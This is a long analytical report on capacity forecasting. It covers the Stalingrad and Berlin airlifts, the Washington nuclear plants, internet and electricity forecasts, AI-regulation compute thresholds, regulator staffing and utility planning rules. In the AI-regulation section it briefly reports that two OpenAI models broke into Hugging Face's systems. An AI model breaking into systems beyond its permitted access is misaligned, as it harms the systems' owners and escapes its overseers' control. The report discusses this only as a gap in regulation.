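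Several German air force officers calculated whether the Stalingrad airlift was feasible. Martin Fiebig, whose air corps would have to fly the supplies, told the army on 21 November that the task was impossible. His superior, Wolfram von Richthofen, telephoned senior commanders that night with the same warning, but nobody would put him through to Hitler. Jeschonnek, who had thought the airlift possible, soon changed his mind. His supply officer had also found that the "250 kg" and "1,000 kg" containers in Jeschonnek's calculations were named after the bombs they replaced and held only about two-thirds of those weights.

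Hermann Göring, the air force's commander, forbade Jeschonnek to tell Hitler about the containers and repeated that the air force could do the job. Like Robert Nathan's committee in Washington that autumn, Zeitzler had figures showing that a programme was impossible. Hayward thinks Zeitzler confronted Göring with them on about 27 November, three days after Hitler's order. The missing check was therefore procedural, in that Hitler could decide without hearing from the commanders who would fly the supplies.

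FoxTale Book Shoppe's *Stalingrad Airlift 1942–43* describes a history by William Hiestand, who puts less weight on the number of aircraft. He argues that Germany had enough in theory, but that poor maintenance, bad weather and the Soviet air blockade defeated the airlift. The two accounts are closer than they seem, because not all of Germany's theoretical capacity was available. If every Ju 52 in the air force had flown to Stalingrad once a day, they could have carried 1,500 tons, but Germany was also using 250 of them to take troops to Tunisia.

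### Berlin, 1948–49

The Soviet Union cut West Berlin's road, rail and barge links on 24 June 1948, when the city had enough supplies for three or four weeks. General Lucius Clay, the American military governor, organised an airlift but did not expect it to sustain the civilian population. The city needed about 4,500 tons a day, according to PBS, and the first day's flights brought 80 tons. A maximum American effort on 4 July delivered only 675 tons, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, and the crews could not have kept up that pace for long.

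Clay's doubts were reasonable for the aircraft he had. Monthly records in Harrington's *The Air Force Can Deliver Anything* show an average load of 2.5 tons per flight in June. At that load, delivering 4,500 tons a day would have taken 1,800 landings, or one every 48 seconds, while the busiest day of the airlift had 1,398.

The mistake was to treat the first fleet as fixed. The C-54, a four-engined transport, carried about 9.5 tons, so 4,500 tons would take fewer than 500 landings. Within about six weeks Colonel Theodore Milton had estimated, with a slide rule and what he later called "various other guesses", that the job needed 225 C-54s. His estimate held up well. In mid-July each C-54 was delivering an average of 18.1 tons a day, so 225 would have carried about 4,100 tons a day. By 9 September the average was 25.6 tons, enough for 225 aircraft to carry about 5,800 tons a day.

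The table compares the Stalingrad airlift as Hitler ordered it with the American part of the Berlin airlift in April 1949. The Berlin figures are calculated from recorded flights and deliveries. They count every C-54 in Europe as available, including those under repair, but not those that had gone back to the United States for maintenance.

| | Stalingrad, as ordered | Berlin, April 1949 |
|---|---|---|
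| Aircraft | 147 | 293 |
| Availability | 35% | 77% |
| Flights per available aircraft per day | 1 | 2.8 |
| Load, in metric tons | 2 | 9 |
| Deliveries per day, in metric tons | 103 | about 5,700 |

The Americans had only twice as many aircraft but could deliver 55 times as much, because the other three factors were also higher and capacity is the product of all four. Larger loads made the biggest difference. They also eased pressure on Berlin's runways, because every landing took up time whatever the size of the aircraft. Even on the busiest day, the older C-47s, carrying about 3 tons each, would have brought in only about 4,200 tons.

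Airlift capacity also depended on airfields. Soviet troops overran the main German supply base on 24 December 1942 and captured the best airfield inside the Stalingrad pocket in mid-January. In Berlin, up to 17,000 residents helped build a third airfield in three months. The Americans moved some C-54s to Fassberg, a British base closer to the city, where each did the work of 1.6 aircraft at the original American bases.

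General William Tunner, who took over the airlift at the end of July, found that aircraft were spending 75 minutes on the ground in Berlin although unloading took less than 20. Crews were walking to the operations office for flight clearances and then to the snack bar. Tunner ordered them to stay with their aircraft and had clearances, weather reports and coffee brought out by jeep. The average stop fell to 30 minutes.

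On 13 August heavy rain and a crash disrupted landings, and soon nearly two dozen aircraft were circling over the city in cloud. After that, any pilot who missed a landing had to fly home with the cargo still on board, which wasted one trip but no longer delayed every aircraft behind it.

Weather remained a serious threat. In November 1948 pilots could fly by sight for only 63 of the month's 720 hours, and total deliveries fell 23 per cent from October. Ground controllers used radar to guide pilots down through the fog, and better approach lights helped them find the runway.

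Soviet forces could have done much more damage to the Berlin airlift than the fog did. Harrington counts about 360 incidents of clear interference with American aircraft, but Soviet forces never tried to shoot down the transports. Clay feared that jamming the landing radar could cut deliveries by 25 to 30 per cent. At Stalingrad, Soviet aircraft destroyed 87 planes on German airfields between 25 December and 9 January alone, and about 1,100 German airmen died in the airlift, according to *The Stalingrad airlift statistics*.

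The Berlin airlift's success also depended on the city using less. The city government had asked for 750 pounds of coal per household for the winter, and most households got 25. A ration of 300 pounds would have required 130,000 tons, but stocks at the end of December were 70,000 tons. The winter was also unusually mild. Smuggling and permitted trade with the Soviet zone may have supplied a fifth of the goods that reached West Berlin, according to research by William Stivers that Harrington cites.

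British operations analysts predicted in September, and again on 10 December, that the airlift would fail, but by 11 January they had become optimistic. Their warnings were reasonable, since coal stocks in early January would have lasted only about three weeks.

To catch Clay's error, a planner would have had to ask whether each factor in the formula could change, how soon, and what resources that would take. Loads could rise within weeks, and a new airfield took three months. By April 1949 the airlift was tying up 312 of the 444 C-54s that the American air force and navy owned, and military leaders worried that too few would be left if war broke out elsewhere.

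### The Washington nuclear plants

The Washington Public Power Supply System, which built power stations for public utilities in the Pacific Northwest, finished only one of its five nuclear plants and defaulted on its bonds in 1983. It had acted on forecasts, made in the late 1960s and early 1970s, of serious electricity shortages by the 1980s if demand kept growing 7 per cent a year.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists considers the forecasters' reasoning to have been sound at the time. The trend was real, but a plan with such a long lead time was very sensitive to changes in it. Over 15 years, growth of 7 per cent a year multiplies demand by 2.8, while growth of 2 per cent multiplies it by 1.35. A utility that builds for 7 per cent growth and gets 2 per cent ends up with about twice the capacity it needs.

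The plants themselves added to the slowdown in demand that followed the energy shocks of the 1970s. The estimated cost of all five rose from about $4 billion to about $24 billion. Electricity prices in the region rose steeply, partly to pay for the plants, so customers used less. A forecast that extended past growth left out this effect.

The agency cancelled plants 4 and 5 in January 1982 and later stopped work on two others. Only plant 2 opened, in 1984. The agency defaulted on the bonds that had paid for plants 4 and 5. The bonds lost nearly 90 per cent of their value almost at once, and bondholders, some of whom had invested their retirement savings, waited a decade for final settlements.

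Some planners had seen the danger early. In 1976 Seattle's city council considered a study of its future demand and chose energy conservation over a share in plants 4 and 5. The agency could have run a similar study before committing to each plant, testing several growth rates and allowing for higher prices.

The Bulletin recommends a similar approach for data centres. If a utility needs a new plant in seven out of nine scenarios, the plant may be a safe investment, and the utility can take precautions against the other two. In the Pacific Northwest, the first plant might have passed this test, but the fifth would probably have failed.

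The Bulletin also recommends take-or-pay contracts, which resemble the minimum payments in large-load tariffs. Plants 4 and 5 had broadly similar contracts, under which 88 utilities had agreed to pay for the plants whether or not they ever produced power. But in June 1983 Washington's supreme court ruled that the state's public utilities had lacked the legal authority to sign them, and the default followed a month later. A planner who counts on such a contract should check that the customer has the legal authority to sign it and the money to honour it.

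### Internet traffic that doubled every 100 days

In April 1998 the US Department of Commerce reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, which is about 12.5-fold growth a year. The claim came from the internet industry, and executives at UUNET, a large network operator owned by the telephone company WorldCom, made similar claims.

Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at the telephone company AT&T, checked the claim in 1998 by collecting traffic and capacity figures from network operators and large users. They found that traffic was only roughly doubling each year. The claim had briefly been true. Traffic on the main American networks rose from about 16 terabytes (trillion bytes) a month at the end of 1994 to about 1,500 at the end of 1996, doubling every 112 days. By the end of 1997 it was between 2,500 and 4,000, so growth had already slowed sharply.

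Executives also often quoted growth in their networks' capacity as though it were growth in traffic. Capacity can grow much faster than traffic for a while, especially when companies build ahead of demand.

Anyone could have tested the claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days by working out what it implied, without data from the network operators. At that rate, traffic would have grown about 2,000-fold from 3,000 terabytes a month at the end of 1997 to the end of 2000. Every American would then have had to receive about 64 kilobits a second, day and night, when most homes with internet access still used telephone modems with a maximum speed of 56 kilobits a second.

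Telecommunications companies built for the faster growth. By 2001, analysts estimated that less than 5 per cent of America's long-distance fibre capacity was in use. Prices collapsed, and several network owners went bankrupt, including Global Crossing and WorldCom in 2002. WorldCom, however, had also committed a huge accounting fraud.

The low utilisation exaggerates the waste. Digging a trench costs far more than the extra fibre, so it makes sense to lay spare strands. Companies had also underestimated supply. New equipment could send many colours of light through the same strand at once, which multiplied the capacity of cables already in the ground. Even accurate traffic forecasts would therefore have led to some overbuilding.

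### Computers and half of America's electricity

In May 1999 Peter Huber and Mark Mills wrote in Forbes that the internet was using about 8 per cent of American electricity, and all computing about 13 per cent. They thought it reasonable to expect half of the grid to power the digital economy within ten years. The article drew on a report by Mills for the Greening Earth Society, a group with ties to the coal industry.

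Jonathan Koomey and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory checked Mills's 8 per cent estimate that December. For each type of equipment, they replaced his assumptions with measurements where they had them. Mills had assumed, for example, that a personal computer and its accessories drew 1,000 watts, while a typical computer and monitor drew closer to 150. With the corrected figures, the internet used about an eighth as much electricity as Mills had estimated, or roughly 1 per cent of the national total.

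In 2001 the laboratory made a fuller count and estimated that all office and network equipment used about 2 per cent of American electricity. Including telephone networks and the manufacture of the equipment raised the estimate to about 3 per cent. In 2010, a year after the forecast's deadline, data centres used about 2 per cent.

A planner could also have rejected the forecast without measuring anything. If computing started at 13 per cent of electricity use and other uses stayed constant, computing could reach half only if total use grew by 74 per cent in ten years, or 5.7 per cent a year. During the 1990s, total use had grown by about 2 per cent a year. Utilities would have had to build power stations far faster than they were planning to, or other customers would have had to use much less.

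### Comparing the errors

| Case | Main mistake | Size of the error | When better evidence existed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stalingrad | Ignored availability and real loads | Minimum need was 2.6 times actual deliveries | Before Hitler's order |
| Berlin | Treated the first fleet as fixed | American deliveries in April 1949 were 9 times the 4 July effort | Within weeks |
| Washington plants | Extended a trend over a long lead time | One plant finished out of five | By 1976 |
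| Internet traffic | Treated a two-year burst as a lasting trend | 12.5-fold annual growth claimed, about 2-fold measured | By 1998 |
| Computer electricity | Guessed the power that equipment draws | Starting figure 8 times too high | Within seven months |

Better measurement would have corrected the estimates of a supply container's load or a computer's wattage, but it would not have prevented the errors about trends. Electricity demand had in fact grown 7 per cent a year, and internet traffic had doubled about every 100 days. Testing those forecasts required asking what the world would look like if the trend continued and whether customers would pay for the growth.

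Lead times affected how much damage each error did. Tunner could add aircraft in batches, see what they delivered and send them home if the blockade ended. The Washington agency had to commit billions of dollars years before it knew how much power people would buy. A rough estimate like Milton's may be good enough for a plan that someone can adjust every week, but building a nuclear plant requires a much stronger estimate.

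These cases don't show how often planners make such mistakes, because historians and journalists retell them for their dramatic results. Few people write about a power station that opened on time and sold as much electricity as its owners expected. Four of the five estimates were too optimistic about supply or overstated demand, but that proportion reflects which stories became famous. To find out how common each error is, a planner needs complete records, such as the comparison of 12 western utilities' forecasts with their later demand.

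People can also draw the wrong lesson from the best-known cases. Someone who remembered only the 1999 forecast would have expected every prediction of rising computer demand to be too high, yet S&P Global's forecast of American data centre power for the end of 2025 was about 10 per cent too low. The Berlin airlift might have failed in a colder winter, though it is often cited as proof that determined people can overcome a capacity limit. Jeschonnek also relied on a famous success when he told Hitler about Demyansk.

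## Capacity assumptions inside AI regulation

The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use a compute threshold to decide which AI models need the closest attention. A threshold works as intended only if dangerous abilities require large training runs, few developers can afford such runs, and someone can measure the computation. Both laws also assume that regulators will have the staff and technical standards they need when the laws' requirements take effect.

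### What the two thresholds trigger

In the EU, a model that can do a wide range of tasks counts as general-purpose AI if it was trained with at least 10^23 FLOP, according to Digital Magazin's *Neu*. Its developer must document it and comply with copyright law. From 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes a "systemic risk", and the developer must also assess risks, test the model for dangerous abilities, protect it from cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also designate models below this threshold as posing systemic risk. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

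California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. Developers must publish a report on each new model above it and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

Both thresholds refer to total operations, not operations per second. Digital Magazin finds that even official documents confuse the two measures, and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes thresholds as rates. Performing 10^25 operations per second would require about ten billion H100s.

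### Whether dangerous abilities need large training runs

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models released that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. The models below that level included some that had advanced the state of the art, and some had used considerably less computation. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training computation and that many recent gains came from better algorithms, according to IT之家.

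Older models also seem to have gained ability without much more computation. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Epoch AI's rough estimates of the computation are 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for 3.5 and 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP for 3.7.

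Anthropic's statement covers most but not all of its models. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in the LessWrong discussion *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the largest Claude models could still have exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Nesov had guessed that the Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and has now halved the estimate of the hardware used.

The disclosure is strong evidence against relying on the 10^26 threshold alone. If one Anthropic model has crossed it, SB 53 covers the company, but the law's duties for individual models don't apply to models below the threshold. McCandlish said that reliance on this threshold had already left one incident outside regulation, in which two OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers, although it expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of its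 competitors.

The disclosure is much weaker evidence against the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because a model trained with less than 10^26 can still be well above it. But better algorithms gradually weaken any fixed threshold. Nesov guesses that methods introduced in 2026 achieve with 10^26 FLOP what previously took 3 × 10^26. If efficiency tripled every year, an ability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would need 10^25 in about two years.

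Anthropic still spends billions of dollars a quarter on computing power, so the disclosure also does not show that computing power has stopped mattering. A threshold for a single model leaves out the share used for experiments and for serving customers.

### Whether only a few developers can afford them

At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 performs about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour in 16-bit arithmetic. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 7 million chip-hours. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, that run costs about $14 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million.

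In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (March 2024), Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, pointed out that many companies can afford $14 million and predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it had expected. By mid-2025, Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP included 12 developers, among them the Saudi oil company Aramco and France's Mistral. Clark gave no number, so the list doesn't show whether he was right.

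The assumption holds better for the most advanced models. According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), developing one now costs billions of dollars, and only five companies have been able to spend that much. But the cost of reaching a fixed compute threshold keeps falling. If computation per dollar grows 1.35-fold a year, as Redwood Research estimated, a training run of 10^25 FLOP will cost about $4 million in four years.

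### Whether anyone can measure the computation

Developers can calculate a model's total computation from their own records, but outsiders often have to infer it from how well the model performs. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose computation it knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For one DeepSeek model, the estimate was 4.6 times too high.

Such errors matter most near a threshold. Epoch AI identified 33 public models above 10^25 FLOP and couldn't rule out that another 22 also exceeded it. For 12 of the 33, the estimate is at most 2.2 times the threshold, although some of these estimates are based on published details and should be more accurate.

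Outsiders had overestimated Anthropic's figures before. In early 2025 the company told an article's author that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, according to a note reproduced by Willison (2025).

Regulators could get better numbers by requiring records. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log all their chip-hours by type of work. They estimate that strong audits could keep the error to about 6 per cent even if companies tried to cheat, but nobody has yet run such a system at full scale. The estimate also concerns how a company divides its computing, not one model's total. The law would still have to define that total, for instance by specifying whether it includes the computation another model used to generate the training data.

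### Forecasts of how many models will cross the lines

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models in three steps:

1. Project the world's AI computation, which they expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year.
2. Assign 40 per cent of it to training released models, falling to 30 per cent from 2027.
3. Divide that share among models of different sizes. In 2023, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 per cent of it.

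Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) used a similar method. The table gives median forecasts of the cumulative number of models, with 90 per cent ranges for Kumar and Manning.

| Forecast | Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10^25 | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Kumar and Manning | 10^26 | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
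| Epoch AI | 10^26 | about 10 | about 30 | |

Epoch AI expected more than 200 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2030, with 61 in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one. It had lowered its investment assumptions after finding that the training runs would need an unreasonably large amount of electricity for 2030 in two of the three scenarios.

Epoch AI counted 33 models above 10^25 by mid-2025, close to the 34 or so that Kumar and Manning's forecast implies. Fewer models than expected were above 10^26. Epoch AI listed only two, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and calls its estimate for Opus 4 speculative. Grok 4 later became the third known case. If other developers have also used less computation than outsiders thought, the forecasts of 24 to 30 such models by the end of 2026 are probably too high.

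The match at 10^25 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecast and the count rely on the same database. Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020 to 2023 and found every observed count within their ranges, but they fitted the method to data from those same years. For 2024, their method gave 23 models against 24 observed, after they set the size of that year's largest model to its estimated value.

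These numbers don't directly measure a regulator's workload. The EU doesn't regulate models sold only in China, for example, but it may regulate companies that modify someone else's model, and neither forecast counts those companies.

### The case for keeping thresholds as a first filter

A regulator can't examine every model closely. By May 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably used more than 10^23 FLOP in training. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP cuts that list by about 90 per cent. Before training starts, developers also know roughly how much compute they will use, but they can't test a model's abilities until it exists. Kumar and Manning favour compute thresholds as an initial filter for reasons like these, as does *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*.

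A filter can have a low compute threshold if it triggers only light duties, such as registering the model and reporting test results. Regulators can then reserve inspections for models that perform worryingly well. On Kumar and Manning's median forecast, lowering a threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would raise the number of models covered at the end of 2026 from 24 to 77. Applying the lower threshold only to large developers, as Anthropic suggests, would make the increase smaller.

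Kumar and Manning also considered a threshold that moves with the largest training run. If it covered every model within a factor of ten of the largest, about 15 new models a year would qualify, which would keep the work manageable. The largest known run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would now be 5 × 10^25 FLOP. But a model that is dangerous today doesn't become safe when someone trains a bigger one, and a regulator would need to know the size of the largest run to set the threshold correctly.

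Some proposals rely on other measures. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would have based audits on a company's revenue and resources, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill's obligations would depend on what a system can do. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan wants to combine tests of finished models with outside auditors inside companies. His *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) responds to OpenAI's proposal to base limits partly on pretraining loss, which leaves out what models learn from reinforcement learning.

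### How much work a regulator can do

A regulator's throughput can be calculated the same way as a factory's. Suppose that evaluating a model takes four people six weeks, or 24 person-weeks. If each evaluator works 44 weeks a year and spends 60 per cent of that time on evaluations, one evaluator can complete the equivalent of 1.1 evaluations a year. The table applies this invented workload to Kumar and Manning's forecasts for 10^25.

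| Year | New models, median forecast | Evaluators needed | New models, high forecast | Evaluators needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 32 | 29 | 55 | 50 |
| 2027 | 40 | 36 | 82 | 75 |
| 2028 | 48 | 44 | 105 | 95 |

If recruiting and training an evaluator takes a year, the regulator has to decide by the end of 2026 how many it will need in early 2028. Hiring for the high forecast would cost about twice as much and might leave half the staff underused. The regulator could instead hire for the median forecast and arrange for outside evaluators to help if more models arrive.

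More staff won't help if the binding constraint is a missing standard. The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, were due to start on 2 August 2026. In 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them because the technical standards companies would follow to comply were late. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and toys.

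National regulators were also behind schedule. 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would act as their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025. The extra time will help only if governments use it to set up those offices.

The Commission must now decide by 2 August 2027 which requirements to relax for products that other EU laws already regulate, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. That leaves companies a year to adapt before the duties apply, or less if the decision is late.

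The delay doesn't affect the duties for general-purpose models, which the Commission's AI Office enforces. But the office's workload is growing. The 2026 amendments made it the only supervisor for some systems built on those models and for AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. The Commission has also opened separate channels for public complaints, for companies that build on others' models and for whistleblowers. More reports should help the office find problems but will also give it more to read. The European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act complained, according to 高, that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post.

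American export-control officials have to find out where chips go after a sale. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress that he hadn't known of Nvidia chips being diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned his claim to Bloomberg that he had "counted every one" of the chips sold to Megaspeed.

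Inspectors can check a random sample of chips instead of every one. At 30 seconds each, checking the serial numbers of 100,000 chips would take one person more than 100 working days. Checking a random sample of 300 would take two and a half hours, and if 1 per cent of the chips were missing, the sample would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. The inspectors have to choose the serial numbers themselves and insist on seeing those exact chips. Sampling saves much less time when smugglers buy through hundreds of small companies, because inspectors are then limited by how many visits they can make.

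### Whether the rules would start in time

Three major bills on advanced AI were pending in Congress in early December 2026. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre limit how fast capabilities, or inputs such as computing power, may grow. The MONITOR Act would require a licence before release. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Both it and the MONITOR Act would rely on independent organisations to check models.

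Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but think its timing is its biggest problem. The table counts the EU dates from August 2024, when the EU's AI Act entered into force.

| Measure | Time before it applies |
|---|---|
| EU fines for general-purpose model developers | 24 months |
| EU duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 40 months, originally 24 |
| EU duties for high-risk AI in products | 48 months, originally 36 |
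| Most of the SAFE AI Act | 18 months |
| Emergency halting orders under the SAFE AI Act | Almost none |

Eighteen months is quick by the EU's standards, but AI is advancing faster than it was when the EU wrote its law. The independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If that pace continued, 18 months would bring as much progress as two to four and a half years at the old rate.

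*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* extrapolates from METR's findings to suggest that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, may be less than a year away, before the end of 2027. Even if the SAFE AI Act became law on 1 January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028. The author calls the extrapolation naive, and it could be wrong by years, but a law meant to control this development has to allow for its coming early.

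Passing the law also takes time. Eleven other AI bills cleared a House committee in the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. If the SAFE AI Act passed in July 2027, most of its measures would start in January 2029.

Removing the 18-month wait would not get evaluators or standards to the government any sooner. The EU allowed 24 months for its stand-alone high-risk duties and still had to postpone them. Congress could instead set a date for each duty based on what that duty requires. Companies could report incidents and training computation within weeks, because they already have the information, while safety standards would take longer to write. Early reports would also make the emergency powers more useful, since an official can't halt a dangerous model without knowing that it exists.

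Outside auditors are another possible bottleneck. In early December the White House told leading developers to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. METR's analysis of Anthropic's internal data took about 11 weeks. A team working at that speed could finish four such reviews a year, so reviewing five companies twice a year would take three teams. Developers may be able to sign contracts by 31 December, but auditors could not finish most reviews until well into 2027.

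## Deciding how far to rely on an estimate

A forecast can give a range, but a regulator has to hire a specific number of evaluators and a utility has to order a power station of a specific size. The middle of the range is the right choice only if having too much is as bad as having too little.

### Choosing a level when the errors cost different amounts

Economists use the newsvendor rule, named after a seller who has to order newspapers before knowing how many people will buy one:

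percentile to plan for = cost of one unit too little ÷ (cost of one unit too little + cost of one unit too much)

If each megawatt of unmet demand costs 3 units and each idle megawatt costs 1, the planner should build for the 75th percentile of demand. At that level, the next megawatt has a 25 per cent chance of being needed, so its expected saving is 0.25 × 3 = 0.75. It has a 75 per cent chance of standing idle, so its expected cost is 0.75 × 1 = 0.75. Another megawatt is therefore worth adding only below the 75th percentile.

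The course notes *Shortage Penalty* reach the same percentile in an example about selling newspapers. A copy costs the seller $1 and sells for $3, so a missed sale loses $2 and an unsold copy loses $1, which gives the 67th percentile. Adding $1 for the goodwill lost when a customer is disappointed raises it to the 75th.

The table applies the rule to an invented forecast with a normal distribution, a mean of 1,000 MW and a standard deviation of 300 MW.

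| Cost of a missing megawatt : cost of an idle one | Percentile | Capacity to plan for |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 25th | 800 MW |
| 1 : 1 | 50th | 1,000 MW |
| 3 : 1 | 75th | 1,200 MW |
| 9 : 1 | 90th | 1,380 MW |

The cost of falling one unit short is the loss it causes minus what the unit would have cost. Suppose a megawatt of dependable supply costs $120,000 a year, about the capped price in PJM's July auction, and going without it costs customers $480,000. The net loss is $360,000, three times the $120,000 wasted on a megawatt that isn't needed, so the right level is the 75th percentile. Using the full $480,000 would wrongly give the 80th. If the utility could sell an idle megawatt to a neighbour for $60,000, overbuilding would cost only $60,000 per megawatt, and the right level would rise to the 86th percentile.

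Different uses of one forecast can justify different levels, which is why California uses a higher forecast to plan local equipment than to plan statewide generation. People who can't quantify the harm from their errors can also apply the rule in reverse, by working out what ratio of harms their chosen level implies. An export-control official who plans for the 90th percentile of Huawei's output is treating underestimating by one chip as nine times as harmful as overestimating by one chip, and can ask whether the government shares that view.

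### When the rule fails

This answer depends on the probabilities being accurate. If the standard deviation in the example is really 600 MW, the 75th percentile is about 1,400 MW instead of 1,200. A planner who trusts the ends of a range but not the probabilities between them can minimize the largest possible loss instead. If demand could be anywhere from 400 to 1,600 MW, and each MW costs 3 if short and 1 if excess, the planner should build 1,300 MW. The shortage would then cost 300 × 3 = 900 if demand is 1,600 MW, and the excess would cost 900 × 1 = 900 if demand is 400 MW. Building any other amount would make one of these losses larger.

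The rule is hard to apply when a shortage would be catastrophic. If a missing unit costs 999 times as much as an idle one, the rule calls for the 99.9th percentile, which nobody can estimate from ten or twenty past projects. The cost per missing unit is also no longer constant. Customers may volunteer to cover the first 100 missing megawatts, but a shortage of 1,000 may black out a city. Grid operators therefore set a reliability standard, such as PJM's one day of shortage in ten years, and look for the cheapest way to meet it. They also need an emergency plan for when the estimate behind the standard is wrong.

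The rule also assumes that the planner decides once. Someone who can add capacity later should usually build less now.

### Building in steps

A hypothetical utility may need 600 MW of new gas plant or only 300 MW. Building everything now costs $1.2 billion. It can instead build 300 MW for $600 million, spend $30 million on land, permits and a turbine reservation for the rest, and pay $700 million for the second half if needed. If both outcomes are equally likely, the staged plan costs $980 million on average. Building everything now is cheaper on average only if the chance of needing the second half exceeds 81 per cent. If the second half would arrive late and cost customers another $200 million, that threshold falls to 63 per cent.

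The utility should decide in advance what will trigger the second stage, because by the time that stage is due, people will have careers and money tied up in continuing. A good trigger is something an outsider can observe, and it specifies a date and an action: "If the site draws 200 MW by January 2029, we order the second plant; if not, we sell the turbine reservation."

The trigger has to come early enough to act on. A plant that takes four years to build and has to run in 2032 needs a decision by early 2028, when the site may not have opened. Metered load would come too late, so the utility has to rely on weaker evidence, such as deposits, chip orders and foundations. Once the site is open, the utility can use metered load to decide on things with short lead times, such as batteries.

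Utilities find it harder to expand gradually for data centres than for ordinary growth. Cohen, Beyer and Shwisberg's *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand* notes that utilities have coped with faster growth before, but one campus can now need as much electricity as a small city. Smaller resources, such as home batteries, rooftop solar and flexible demand, help. T&D World's *Brattle, Pew Report Finds Distributed Energy Resources Could Avoid $614 Billion* describes a model in which greater use of them cuts the cost of overbuilding by $33 billion, or about 40 per cent, between 2030 and 2040 if load falls short of forecasts. Pew, which commissioned the report, campaigns for these resources.

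### Making the people who supply the numbers pay for errors

When reserving a megawatt costs a developer nothing, the newsvendor rule gives the 100th percentile of its possible demand, so the developer asks for the most it could ever use. Charging for unused capacity lowers that percentile.

E3's *Beyond the Headlines* (2026), by an energy consultancy, describes three common charges:

- A minimum bill. Indiana Michigan Power charges for at least 80 per cent of contracted capacity, or of the customer's highest past demand if that is greater.
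- Collateral, such as cash or a bank's letter of credit, which the utility can keep if the customer goes bankrupt. Evergy in Missouri requires two years of minimum bills.
- An exit fee. AEP Ohio lets customers leave after five years, with three years' notice, if they pay another 36 months of minimum charges.

These terms are getting stricter. In a review of 55 large-load tariffs reported by the American Public Power Association, the median minimum contract was 12 years for tariffs proposed since 2025 and five years for earlier ones. Pennsylvania's model tariff makes customers pay minimum charges even if they end service, according to K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff For Large Load Customers* (2026).

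E3, apparently working for the data centre company CloudHQ, modelled a 100 MW site in Virginia that never draws power although the utility has built for it. In that case, Dominion's new tariff reduced the uncovered cost by about 86 per cent compared with the old one. If the site did open, the results ranged from a net benefit of $166 million to a net cost of $92 million, so even a strict tariff can leave other customers worse off.

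Some of the risk also lies beyond the end of the contract. A customer that leaves AEP Ohio as early as possible may have paid for only about eight years, while grid equipment typically lasts 50 to 80. The utility then has to find another customer for it. And a charge based only on a site's size gives the developer no reason to choose a place where the grid has room. Travis Kavulla, a former Montana regulator, makes this objection in Energy Central's *Do data centers shift costs to normal utility customers?*

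Utilities also supply estimates, and a minimum bill doesn't change their incentive to forecast high demand. Georgia Power's promise to carry the financial risk of its new projects for three years comes closer to changing that incentive, because it makes the company pay for its own bad forecasts.

### What an error does to other customers' bills

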